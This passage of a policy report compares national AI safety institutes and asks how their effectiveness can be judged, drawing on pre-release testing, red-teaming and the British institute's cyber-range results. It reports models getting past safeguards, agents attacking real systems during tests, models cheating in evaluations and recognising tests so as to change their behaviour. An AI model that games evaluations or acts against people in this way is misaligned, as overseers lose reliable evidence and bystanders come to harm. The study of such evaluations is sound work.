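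### Nine occupied types and nine empty ones

| | Inside a ministry | Agency at arm's length | Independent by statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, no powers | UK, Canada | German institute | – |
| Frontier, borrowed powers | California | – | – |
| Frontier, own powers | New York | – | – |
| Broad, no powers | France, India | US, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | – |
| Broad, borrowed powers | – | – | – |
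| Broad, own powers | EU AI Office | Federal Network Agency | German chamber |

Nine of the eleven national bodies have no powers over companies, and these nine fall into four types. The other two, both German regulators, have broad mandates, as does the EU's AI Office. In the table, only bodies belonging to American states combine a frontier mandate with any power, and one of those has not started work.

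The table overstates how rare some types are, because it contains mostly safety institutes. Of the 144 bodies that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 84 are older institutions with a formal AI mandate, and 15 are data protection authorities. Including the older regulators would add more bodies to the bottom row, and EU data protection authorities would join the German chamber because European law protects them from instructions. The United Arab Emirates also set up a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, with enforcement powers, in June 2026, but neither it nor the older bodies would fill an empty cell.

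### Why the other types are empty

Five of the nine empty types involve borrowed powers. One reason is that Schwab and colleagues use "borrowed authority" to describe whole jurisdictions, not single bodies. A central bank that supervises its licensees' use of AI, for example, is using its own powers when it is classified as a single body. Another reason is that borrowing between bodies requires a link between a tester and an enforcer, which the people designing institutes often deliberately avoid.

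No institute fits these types because there is little demand for them, at least among those who expect companies to cooperate more freely with a body that can't act against them. In Germany, for example, Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may fear that the Federal Network Agency could use information they had voluntarily given the new institute to ask the European Commission to take enforcement action. They therefore suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies at its core, and nothing about a particular developer.

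Two more empty types are regulators of frontier models outside any ministry, one at arm's length and the other independent by statute. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and among the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and South Korea tie a duty to a measurable property of the model itself. The United States has the developers, but the three leading federal bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. If one passed, its regulator would probably fall in the same type as New York's office, and these two types would stay empty. They may also be empty because frontier models have been a legal category for only a few years, and governments often start a new regulator inside a department before separating it.

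The last two types are independent by statute but have no powers. They look politically hard to create, because a minister has to find time in the legislature and give up control of the new body, which can't take unpopular decisions on the minister's behalf. Britain has not taken even the smaller step of moving its institute to arm's length, although the government once promised an AI bill that would do so. In September 2026 Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that no such bill had appeared, despite a change of prime minister. A Labour MP had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but without government backing. When ministers announced further AI plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater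 safeguards*).

Texas comes close to filling one of these cells. Several authorities appoint the members of its AI Council to fixed terms, but the council only advises on policy and does no testing.

Even people who want more freedom for an institute seldom ask for protection from ministers. Pralle and colleagues favour setting up the German institute as a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation. Special legislation lets SPRIND pay more than the normal public scale where there are compelling reasons, and carry over 30 per cent of its annual federal funding into later years. Both freedoms would help an institute that has to compete with AI companies for staff. But the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions, so the German institute would remain the same type.

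### Recoding the American centre

The American centre shows how the scheme handles change. In 2024, as the AI Safety Institute, it was part of NIST and planned to test advanced models before deployment. That made it an arm's-length frontier body without powers, the same type as Germany's institute now. In June 2025 its mandate widened to commercial AI in general, but its agreements stayed voluntary and it stayed in NIST, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. Only its mandate code changed, which moved it into the same type as the institutes of Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

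The American centre's formal position has not changed since. A coder who went by practice would move it inside a ministry in November 2026, or more exactly inside the White House, because one director was removed, the centre was ordered to stop publishing, and it reported informally to the president's staff. The first code measures formal independence and the second measures de facto independence. The typology uses the formal code because every body has founding documents, while good evidence on practice exists for only a few. As a result, the American centre appears further from ministers than the British institute, although it scored slightly lower on Gilardi's index and has had more political interference.

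Its powers are harder to code. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites the export controls on Anthropic and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 to argue that the government now decides when companies may release frontier models. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to coordinate with it on future models. According to CNA, the testing centre "plays a role" in the administration's framework for checking models before deployment. A developer might conclude that the department would act against it for refusing the centre, which would count as borrowed power.

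There is good evidence against this reading, though. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the order, while the department also had a testing agreement with Anthropic. The immediate cause was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. Nothing in that account suggests that a finding by the centre prompted the order. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes the new framework as the work of a group led by the National Security Agency, with no published criteria. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully require licences unless an existing statute or a new one from Congress allowed it.

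"None" is therefore the better code for now, but it could change quickly. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders do not know. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two count as one opinion. If officials published the framework and it allowed the centre's findings to delay a release, the centre would have borrowed powers.

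### Recoding the European AI Office

The EU is hard to classify because either the AI Office or the Commission could be treated as the body. A strict coder could say that the AI Office borrows its powers, because the Commission imposes the fines. Another could treat the Commission as the body, in which case the powers are its own and the EU treaties make it independent of national governments. The next table shows how the EU is classified under each reading.

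| Case | Type | Shares it with |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, 2024 | Frontier, none, arm's length | German institute of 2026 |
| US centre, June 2025 | Broad, none, arm's length | Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| US centre, November 2026, coded by practice and with borrowed powers | Broad, borrowed, ministry | AI Office, if it borrows its powers |
| AI Office, with its own powers | Broad, own, ministry | No other body in the table |
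| AI Office, with powers borrowed from the Commission | Broad, borrowed, ministry | US centre, if coded by practice and with borrowed powers |
| Commission as a whole | Broad, own, independent by statute | German chamber |

One combination of readings puts the American centre and the AI Office in the same type. This makes little sense, because EU law gives the office a defined part in the Commission's decisions, while the American centre has no legal part in the Commerce Department's decisions on exports. Counting a power as a body's own when a law tells the body to use it avoids this result, which is the main reason for choosing that rule.

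Recoding these two bodies does not change the general pattern. Even if every doubtful reading were applied to them, eight national institutes would still have no powers, and no national body would combine a frontier mandate with powers of any kind. Recoding the four uncertain mandates would make slightly more difference, so the division by mandate is less firm than the division between bodies with and without powers. If Japan, Singapore, France and India all moved to "frontier", the number of occupied types would fall from nine to eight, and the number of frontier bodies among the nine institutes without powers would rise from three to seven.

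### Gains and losses against the older schemes

The first-wave classification put the British, American and Japanese institutes in one group, but the new scheme, applied to their 2024 codes, gives each a different type. Part of the reason is that the British institute reported directly to its ministry, while the other two belonged to agencies. Araujo and colleagues recorded this difference in a table but counted all three institutes as governmental. The new scheme uses the difference to classify them. It also covers the Indian, South Korean and German institutes, which the first-wave classification left out because they came later.

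The new scheme has no code for technical capacity, one of the three traits of the first wave. The British institute, with £66 million a year, has the same type as Canada's, for which the Canadian government promised C$50 million in total in 2024. The scheme also doesn't show changes in the risks that a body studies, because the mandate code records only which systems the body covers. The British institute's type therefore stayed the same when it dropped concerns such as bias in 2025, although *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that this change left the people affected with less chance to challenge the institute's work.

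The scheme separates bodies within one country better than the four families of Schwab and colleagues do. Germany had no named family, and a single label would have hidden that its testers have no powers and its regulators do. The scheme also divides the "state as evaluator" family, since the Japanese institute is at arm's length and the British and Canadian ones are inside ministries.

The families show what a country's law requires better than the types do. South Korea obliges developers to manage and assess risk and Singapore does not, yet their institutes share a type because neither takes part in enforcement. Adding a row for the South Korean ministry would solve this only if researchers also added the main enforcement body in every other country.

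Neither the families nor the new scheme shows dependence on a foreign government. None of the British institute's three codes changed when it lost early access to some American models in September 2026 or when it regained access in October. A fourth dimension would record this dependence, but even with two values it would double the number of types to 36, and there are too few bodies to fill them.

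### Types, rankings or profiles

A ranking works when there is one thing to measure and everyone agrees which end is higher. The ladder of powers is a ranking, and so is Gilardi's index of formal independence. Adding the two together is where the trouble starts. Suppose that each body gets a score S, where p is 0 for no powers, 1 for borrowed and 2 for its own, and i is 0 inside a ministry, 1 at arm's length and 2 for independence by statute:

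S = p + i

The German chamber scores highest, with 4, although it has no authority over frontier developers. The American centre and California's emergency office tie with 1, although companies can ignore the centre but must report to the office. The British, Canadian, French and Indian institutes tie for last with 0. Different weights would change the order but not solve the problem, because there is no sensible way to weigh the power to fine a company against independence from ministers. The mandate is even harder to score, since a frontier mandate is neither better nor worse than a broad one.

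Counting rules can also mislead. In the dataset of Schwab and colleagues, Australia has 45 provisions on general-purpose AI and South Korea has 16. Britain has more binding provisions than South Korea, 12 to 8, but only South Korea's place duties on developers of general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions they studied differ in ways that do not fit a single scale from weak to strong.

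A typology is more useful when the combination of traits matters, as it does when choosing cases to compare. To study whether an institute does better at arm's length from government, a researcher could compare Germany's with Britain's, because the two have the same codes for mandate and powers. A government designing a new body can also look at the empty cells in the grid and ask whether others rejected those designs or never considered them.

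With only 14 bodies, however, six of the nine occupied types have a single member, and a type with one member contains less information than a description of that member. Profiles, which show the dated codes and reasons for each body side by side, are better for most practical decisions. A developer deciding whether to give the German institute an unreleased model would learn little from the label "frontier, no powers, arm's length". It would want to know that one of the institute's two host agencies enforces the AI Act and that the government has not yet decided the institute's legal form.

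## How can an institute's effectiveness be judged?

An institute is effective to the extent that it achieves its stated purpose, and these purposes differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, while the EU AI Office has a law to enforce. The UK and the EU also hope that fewer people will come to harm, but nobody can observe that directly.

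A prevented disaster leaves no record, and there is no second Britain without an institute to compare with the real one. Suppose that a catastrophe involving AI had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and that an institute's work cut this to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be:

without the institute: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

with the institute: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A decade without a major AI incident is likely with or without the institute, so it would be almost no evidence that the institute had helped. Smaller incidents are easier to count, but the count rises when more people use AI and when companies start reporting their failures. An institute that persuaded companies to report more failures would make the figures look worse.

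British ministers have not solved the problem of judging their institute's effectiveness. The 2025–26 annual report from DSIT (2026), the science ministry that then housed the institute, puts the institute's work under the heading "technology you can trust". The only indicator under that heading is the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which fell from 68 per cent in mid-2024 to 66 per cent a year later. The survey covers about 50 kinds of harm, most of which probably have little to do with frontier models, so the figure could stay the same whether the institute did excellent work or none.

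### Six measures

Researchers can observe some things that are closer to an institute's daily work.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of major models tested before release | Whether testers see models in time to matter | A two-day test counts the same as a two-month one | Institute and developers |
| Flaws found | Testers' skill and access | Careless developers supply more flaws to find | Institute and developers; the public sees a selection |
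| Flaws fixed | Whether findings improve the product | A fix may stop one attack but not a close variant | Developers, unless the institute retests |
| Decisions changed | Whether anyone acts on the results | Officials may cite a test for a choice already made; quiet advice leaves no trace | Ministers and developers |
| Findings published | Whether outsiders can check and use the work | Rewards volume, and penalises justified secrecy | Anyone |
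| Tools or methods adopted | Whether other experts value the work | A download is not a use | Partly public |

Publications and tools are the easiest results to count but the least directly tied to reducing risk. A delayed release or a repaired safeguard matters more, but the AI company usually holds the evidence.

### The British record

The first measure is the share of major models that an institute tested before release. For Britain, even the number tested before release is not public. DSIT reported in July 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, but that total does not separate tests before release from later ones. The government also refuses to comment on individual models. The best-known gap in pre-release testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, became public mainly because newspapers reported it.

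There is more evidence on flaws, though most of it is vague. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the total in the dozens. But AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, which suggests that finding some proves only that the testers are competent.

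The effort needed to find a flaw is more informative than the number of flaws found. AISI found a 40-fold difference between two models in the expert time needed to get past their safeguards. Repeating this measurement on each new release would show whether safeguards were improving, which a count of flaws cannot do, but not how much of the improvement was due to the institute.

The UK government said in December 2025 that its AI Security Institute was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025). The details of the fixes come from the developers. OpenAI, for example, reruns jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing to check that GPT-6 Astra resists them. That is the right kind of check, but outsiders have to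 rely on the company's account of the result. If the institute retested every flaw it had reported, it could publish the share that developers had fixed without describing the flaws.

AISI lists 41 blog posts from the beginning of February to 26 October 2026, at least five of which announced partnerships or grants. Some of the posts embarrass the institute, which is a better sign than their number. AISI's *Incident Report*, on the agents that attacked real people and systems during tests, explains that the testers had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In October the institute described changes to the security of its evaluations. None of the six measures would count the attacks against the institute, so an assessment should list harm caused by testing separately.

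Inspect, the institute's software for building and running evaluations, is probably its clearest success. The institute made it freely available in April 2024, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This voluntary adoption is better evidence of success than praise from DSIT, the ministry that calls Inspect an international reference point. People can still run poor tests on good software, and an error in a shared tool would affect all its users' results.

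### The December 2026 test

On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network on which testers let a model practise attacks). It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate domains, for ordinary business, administration and research, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

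The model starts on one machine with network access but no login details. Its goal is to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research domain. In earlier ranges, the builders planted a route for the model to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

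A misconfigured router made the task easier than the institute had intended by letting the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. Nobody was defending the network, the models' own safeguards were off, and the builders had disabled a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. The test therefore shows what these models can do once they are inside a well-built network that nobody is watching, but not that they could break into a guarded company from outside.

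The result reached people who could use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, take offline any old systems they cannot monitor, and practise responding to attacks. Haigh conceded that only the urgency of this advice was new. The published test came too late to affect the release of GPT-6 Astra, which had been public since August, but the institute had also tested that model before its release.

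The institute's 2023 founding document gave it the aim of minimising surprise. By that standard the December test was a partial success. The institute had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast was wrong, but the government learned this from its own experiment rather than from an attack.

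### The American record

The American centre's 40 evaluations by May 2026 cannot be compared directly with the 30 models Britain has tested, because one model can go through several evaluations. NIST also has agreements to test models after release. The centre may still have better coverage of American developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that all five major American laboratories had agreed to provide early access.

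Only a few of the 40 evaluations have public results. In late 2024 the centre and the British institute published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Most assessments published since then concern Chinese models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists other work by the centre, including draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, an initiative on standards for AI agents, and a partnership with the nonprofit OpenMined on testing models while keeping data confidential.

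The White House halted publication in June but testing continued, Hindustan Times reported, so a lack of public results since then is weak evidence that the centre found nothing. Outsiders can do little to check that work. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined in November to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents on the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

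This secrecy complicates the comparison by Transformer, in which developers' documents credited the British institute with finding several flaws and the American centre with finding none. This may well be because the British testers are better, but there are other explanations.

The American centre's findings could be secret, because its agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from across the government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. If a weakness could help somebody build a weapon, the centre might tell the developer but never publish it. The agreements also mention "voluntary product improvements", so the centre evidently expects its findings to lead to fixes.

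Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because a developer can credit a tester without describing the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the centre's help with their safeguards in 2025, so they had no general objection to naming it. The centre may have been doing different work by 2026. It often receives models with weakened safeguards or none, which leaves few safeguard flaws to find. The British institute also tests such models, but it has a red team that attacks safeguards directly.

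The comparison covers three models from two companies within a few months. It is good evidence that the British institute did more visible work on safeguards in that period, but poor evidence of how many flaws either body found in total. Each developer could settle that question by publishing how many flaws each government body reported and how many the company fixed, without technical details.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the centre's record on changing decisions, because its tests seem to have had little influence on the June decision about Mythos and Fable.

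### Europe, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

The public record is much thinner for the other bodies.

| Body | Documented output | Measure it bears on | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Formal requests for information, one set of them to more than 30 companies without adequate summaries of training data | Decisions changed | August 2026 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Guidance on evaluating AI systems | Methods adopted | July 2026 |
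| South Korean institute | Part in the Seoul meeting that completed the Network's first joint guidance | Methods adopted | July 2026 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Red-teaming of a frontier model; testing methods | Flaws found; methods adopted | September 2024 (red-teaming); July 2026 (methods) |

The EU AI Office may be the easiest to judge, because the law determines which companies must comply. Anyone can check next year how many of those 30 companies have published an adequate summary. This would measure compliance rather than safety, but it would have a clear baseline and an identified cause. Harder cases, such as the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks, will take longer to judge.

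In Japan, the useful measure would be how many ministries adopt the institute's methods in the check sheets they require from suppliers. In Singapore, a researcher has to separate the institute's work from the government's, since the AI Verify toolkit is a national project that predates the institute. Joint work is also hard to attribute. In July 2025 the International Network reported an exercise on testing AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber-attacks, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each member contributed.

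### What would the developer have found alone?

An institute's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Even a complete list of fixed flaws would overstate that contribution if the developer would soon have found them anyway. GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because many people tested it.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its preliminary evaluations of an upcoming Astra model could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. The company suspected the danger more than three months before the Zero Energy results appeared. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's own automated red-teaming also found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. After further work on the safeguards,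 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in one set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the same model succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but failed against fully hardened targets. The British institute later reported success against a hardened network. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", and the router error helped the models in the British test. If the difference is real, the government's longer and more realistic exercise found a capability that the private test had missed.

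The institute gave the government evidence that didn't depend on the seller and that the NCSC could use in public, but it probably didn't discover that GPT-6 Astra was dangerous. Outside testers may also have contributed to OpenAI's suspicion, which makes it even harder to divide the credit.

A better estimate is possible where testers keep separate lists. Suppose that a developer finds 30 flaws in a model, an institute working independently finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The institute has then added 8 flaws, not 20. The overlap also gives an estimate of the total, using a method that ecologists use to count fish:

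total flaws ≈ (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

The two teams have found 38 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain to be found. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work differently. If both use the same tools, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of remaining flaws too low. To use the method, the developer and the institute would only need to record their findings before exchanging them, and an institute could ask for this in its next access agreement.

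Separate lists of the flaws found by the developer and by the institute would not show whether the developer searched harder because it expected government testing. Any flaws it found for that reason would appear on its own list, so the estimate of the institute's contribution is more likely to be too low in a country where companies take the tests seriously.

### Can evaluations establish that a model is safe?

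Some critics think all these measures reward the wrong activity, because an evaluation cannot show that a model will be safe in real use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI testers cannot prove that a capability is absent, whereas nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of enriched material. Rost, the paper's author, adds that models can sometimes recognise a test, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and change their behaviour.

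In July 2026 the institute reported cheating by models in all its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising an agent's computing limit changed which tasks the agent could solve. A low score may therefore reflect a low computing limit or a model that is holding back.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Before the Zero Energy test, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a real company. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) says that evaluation in artificial environments gives only a limited understanding of real use, and describes government trials of frontier models in cyber defence.

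These criticisms are right about certificates of safety, but governments have other uses for a test. A ministry that learns of a new attack capability can warn hospitals and banks even if it doesn't know how often the attack would work. Haigh took this approach to the December result, telling organisations not to read it as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened network but still advising them to reassess their defences. The NCSC considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier to be out of date.

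A flawed test can still justify action if it finds a dangerous capability, but a clean result should give little reassurance. An institute should therefore get credit for warnings that people acted on, and very little for the number of models in which it found nothing.

The weakness in this reply is that informing a government doesn't make anyone safer until somebody acts. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains that the institute's findings feed into daily work with companies, security agencies and allies, but names few decisions that they changed. Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack had disabled some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. That does not prove the institute failed, since it doesn't run the department's computers. A better test would be whether the organisations that received the NCSC's advice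 now fix vulnerabilities faster than before.

### One assessment on six dimensions

Rost's April 2026 assessment of the British institute is the most structured so far. Its six questions come from political theory, and its four grades are strong, adequate, strained and failing.

| Dimension | Question | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those affected get public reasons that they could accept? | Strained | Ministers created the institute without legislation and narrowed its mandate |
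| Accountability | Can an independent forum see, question and punish? | Adequate | Published evaluations, open tools and scrutiny by Parliament |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct or stop the AI system? | Failing | The institute cannot compel changes or block a release |
| Non-domination | Can affected people contest decisions? | Strained | Companies can withdraw their cooperation |
| Subsidiarity | Is authority at the right level? | Adequate | International coordination and shared tools |
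| Resilience | Would the arrangement survive a shock? | Strained | It has no basis in law and no replacement |

These grades describe the arrangement the institute works within more than its performance. Only the accountability grade depends much on what its staff have produced. The institute fails on corrigibility because it lacks a power that its founders deliberately withheld. Rost gives the companies' own voluntary commitments a higher grade on that dimension, "strained", because a company can at least correct its own model. That higher grade does not show that the companies' promises protect the public better than the institute does.

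Events since April have supported some of the grades and weakened others. Britain's loss of access in September was the kind of withdrawal Rost had warned about, although the White House, not a company, seems to have started it. Rost also described the United States as having withdrawn from joint testing, but in July the two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

No rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses early access. A duty to report each refusal, along with the number of major models released that year, would let outsiders calculate the share the institute had tested before release.

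## Which conditions go with effectiveness?

Outsiders see only part of what an institute achieves, so they can more easily identify the conditions that accompany good results than those that cause them. Eight conditions plausibly accompany effectiveness: money and staff, freedom to pay technical salaries, secure access to models, legal powers, political backing, independence, freedom to publish, and close ties to cyber and intelligence agencies. A condition is necessary if no institute succeeds without it, and sufficient if every institute that has it succeeds. Many conditions are neither and help only in combination. For example, a large budget helps only if the institute has models to test.

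### Money and staff

Most of the cost of testing is paying people to design the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attacks on the Zero Energy network used about $2,000 of model time in total, at the median price, but the British institute had spent five months building the network. An institute with little money can run tests that others have written, but it will struggle to write new ones as fast as models improve.

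*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people a government would need to oversee AI by studying nine older inspection systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the inspecting themselves, and employed more staff, where risks were severe or poorly understood and a few firms dominated the market. Scaled to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, the results suggest a staff of hundreds, with up to a dozen people working on a single threat. The paper calls these figures rough. They are based on how many inspectors governments hire for comparable dangers, which is weaker evidence than a link between staffing and results, because the paper did not measure whether the better-staffed systems worked better.

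The British institute is approaching that size, but the American centre is far below it. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a June 2026 advertisement for a new head, listed about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Transformer reported in July that this was over three times the American centre's staff, so the centre would have about 65 people at most.

Press estimates put the British institute's funding at between almost six and about eight times the American centre's. They probably differ because reporters count different American money. The British institute receives £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Congress gave the American centre $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ABC News uses that $10 million and puts it at one-eighth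 of the British budget. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which adds $5 million a year and brings the multiple to almost six.

Both governments plan to spend more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the British institute an additional £120 million in October but did not state over how many years. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect. According to Roll Call, he also withdrew one that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. With the cap in place, a bigger budget might pay for computers and contracts but few additional testers.

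It is hard to show that funding improves an institute's results, because good results also attract funding. The British institute received the £120 million after it had spent two years building its reputation.

### Pay and legal form

People who can test frontier models can usually also get jobs building them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the American centre needed the means to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" because testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

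Britain gets round this with allowances. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advertisement from the same month, offers £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 is ordinary civil service salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance". The job sits outside the pay framework that the civil service normally uses for digital specialists. The institute's director earns £100,000 to £162,500, according to another copy of the *Director AISI* advertisement, so a senior engineer can earn almost as much as the director.

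In Germany, the debate about the same problem is over legal form. Pralle and colleagues favour a federally owned company because SPRIND, which has that form, has more freedom over pay and budgets than an ordinary agency. Their strongest point is that a company can act faster and more flexibly. It can offer an engineer a job without fitting it into a grade written for administrators, and it need not rush to spend its money before the year ends.

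The British case weakens the pay argument for the company form, however, because an ordinary unit inside a ministry has nearly doubled its top technical salaries without becoming a company. German law may make such pay allowances harder to grant, in which case the company form would be a workaround for a German rule and other countries would have no reason to copy it on those grounds. Changing the form would also take time, since the German institute's provisional core was already working in early August 2026 and would have to be reorganised just after starting.

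Allowances also have a weakness, because they depend on permission from within government that a later government could withdraw more easily than it could wind up a company. An employee considering a move from an AI developer might reasonably ask how long the higher salary will last.

Nobody has published vacancy or departure figures that would show how much pay matters. The British advertisement also offers early access to several frontier models, research without product pressure and opportunities to publish, which some applicants may value more than the allowance. Transformer describes the American centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington despite its small budget. Low pay and a small budget may limit the number of good staff more than their quality.

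### Access and legal powers

Access to unreleased models is the nearest thing to a necessary condition for testing before release. The depth of access also matters. Stein and colleagues distinguish tests that only send a model questions and read the answers from more intrusive tests that examine its internal workings or surround it with extra tools. They think public bodies should run the intrusive tests themselves when national security is involved, because the information is sensitive and private auditors may have conflicts of interest.

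Access to models depends partly on competence. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the British institute had early access because developers respected it. If so, money and staff help an institute get models, and working on those models makes its staff more skilled. But respect did not protect the institute's access in September, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back.

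Access to models is also far from sufficient for effectiveness. The American centre had agreements with all five major American developers, but its tests seem to have had little effect on the government's decisions in June. Institutes that study only open-weight models need no access agreement, although they can start only after a model's release.

Legal powers would secure access, and might also make companies act on the results. Britain's institute has found serious flaws without them. It is unclear whether developers would have fixed more flaws under compulsion, because no institute with a comparable research programme has such powers. The European AI Office has had them only since August 2026 and was still building its own secure testing environments in September. An institute that exists to inform ministers may do well without powers, but one that enforces a law needs them.

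### Political backing

Backing from the top of government gives an institute money, attention and sometimes access to models. Rishi Sunak obtained the first promises of access for the British institute in 2023, and ministers in Andy Burnham's government recovered access in October 2026. So far, the institute has relied on political backing for what other bodies get by statute.

Burnham's new government tested this in July 2026, when it disbanded the institute's parent department. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", and asked whether the institute could keep its momentum. It seems to have kept it. By November the institute belonged to the Cabinet Office and the Budget had promised it more money. In December it published the results from its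 hardest cyber range. Ministers of two parties and several prime ministers have now supported it.

The Budget also shows a limit to this support. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The institute has more experience with such agents than most of government, and the new unit may compete with it for scarce specialists.

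American politicians also back their centre, but the officials who control its work have not given it the same support. The House science committee voted unanimously to establish the centre in law. The White House, however, ordered it to stop publishing its assessments. A month later Kratsios told Congress that the centre would benefit from more resources, but a larger budget is of limited use if the centre cannot publish its results.

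### Security agencies and the freedom to publish

Close ties to cyber and intelligence agencies help because these agencies know how real attackers work and can tell testers whether a simulated attack is realistic. They can also act on a warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did both with Zero Energy, helping to review its design and then advising organisations on the result. In his 2025 letter to Parliament, Kyle also described work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on whether AI could help with dangerous science, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. From September 2025 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

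The American centre also has such ties. The British agencies used their institute's findings, but the executive order of June 2026 moved part of the American centre's testing work to a process in which the National Security Agency has a leading role. The value of close ties therefore depends on whether the institute keeps its work.

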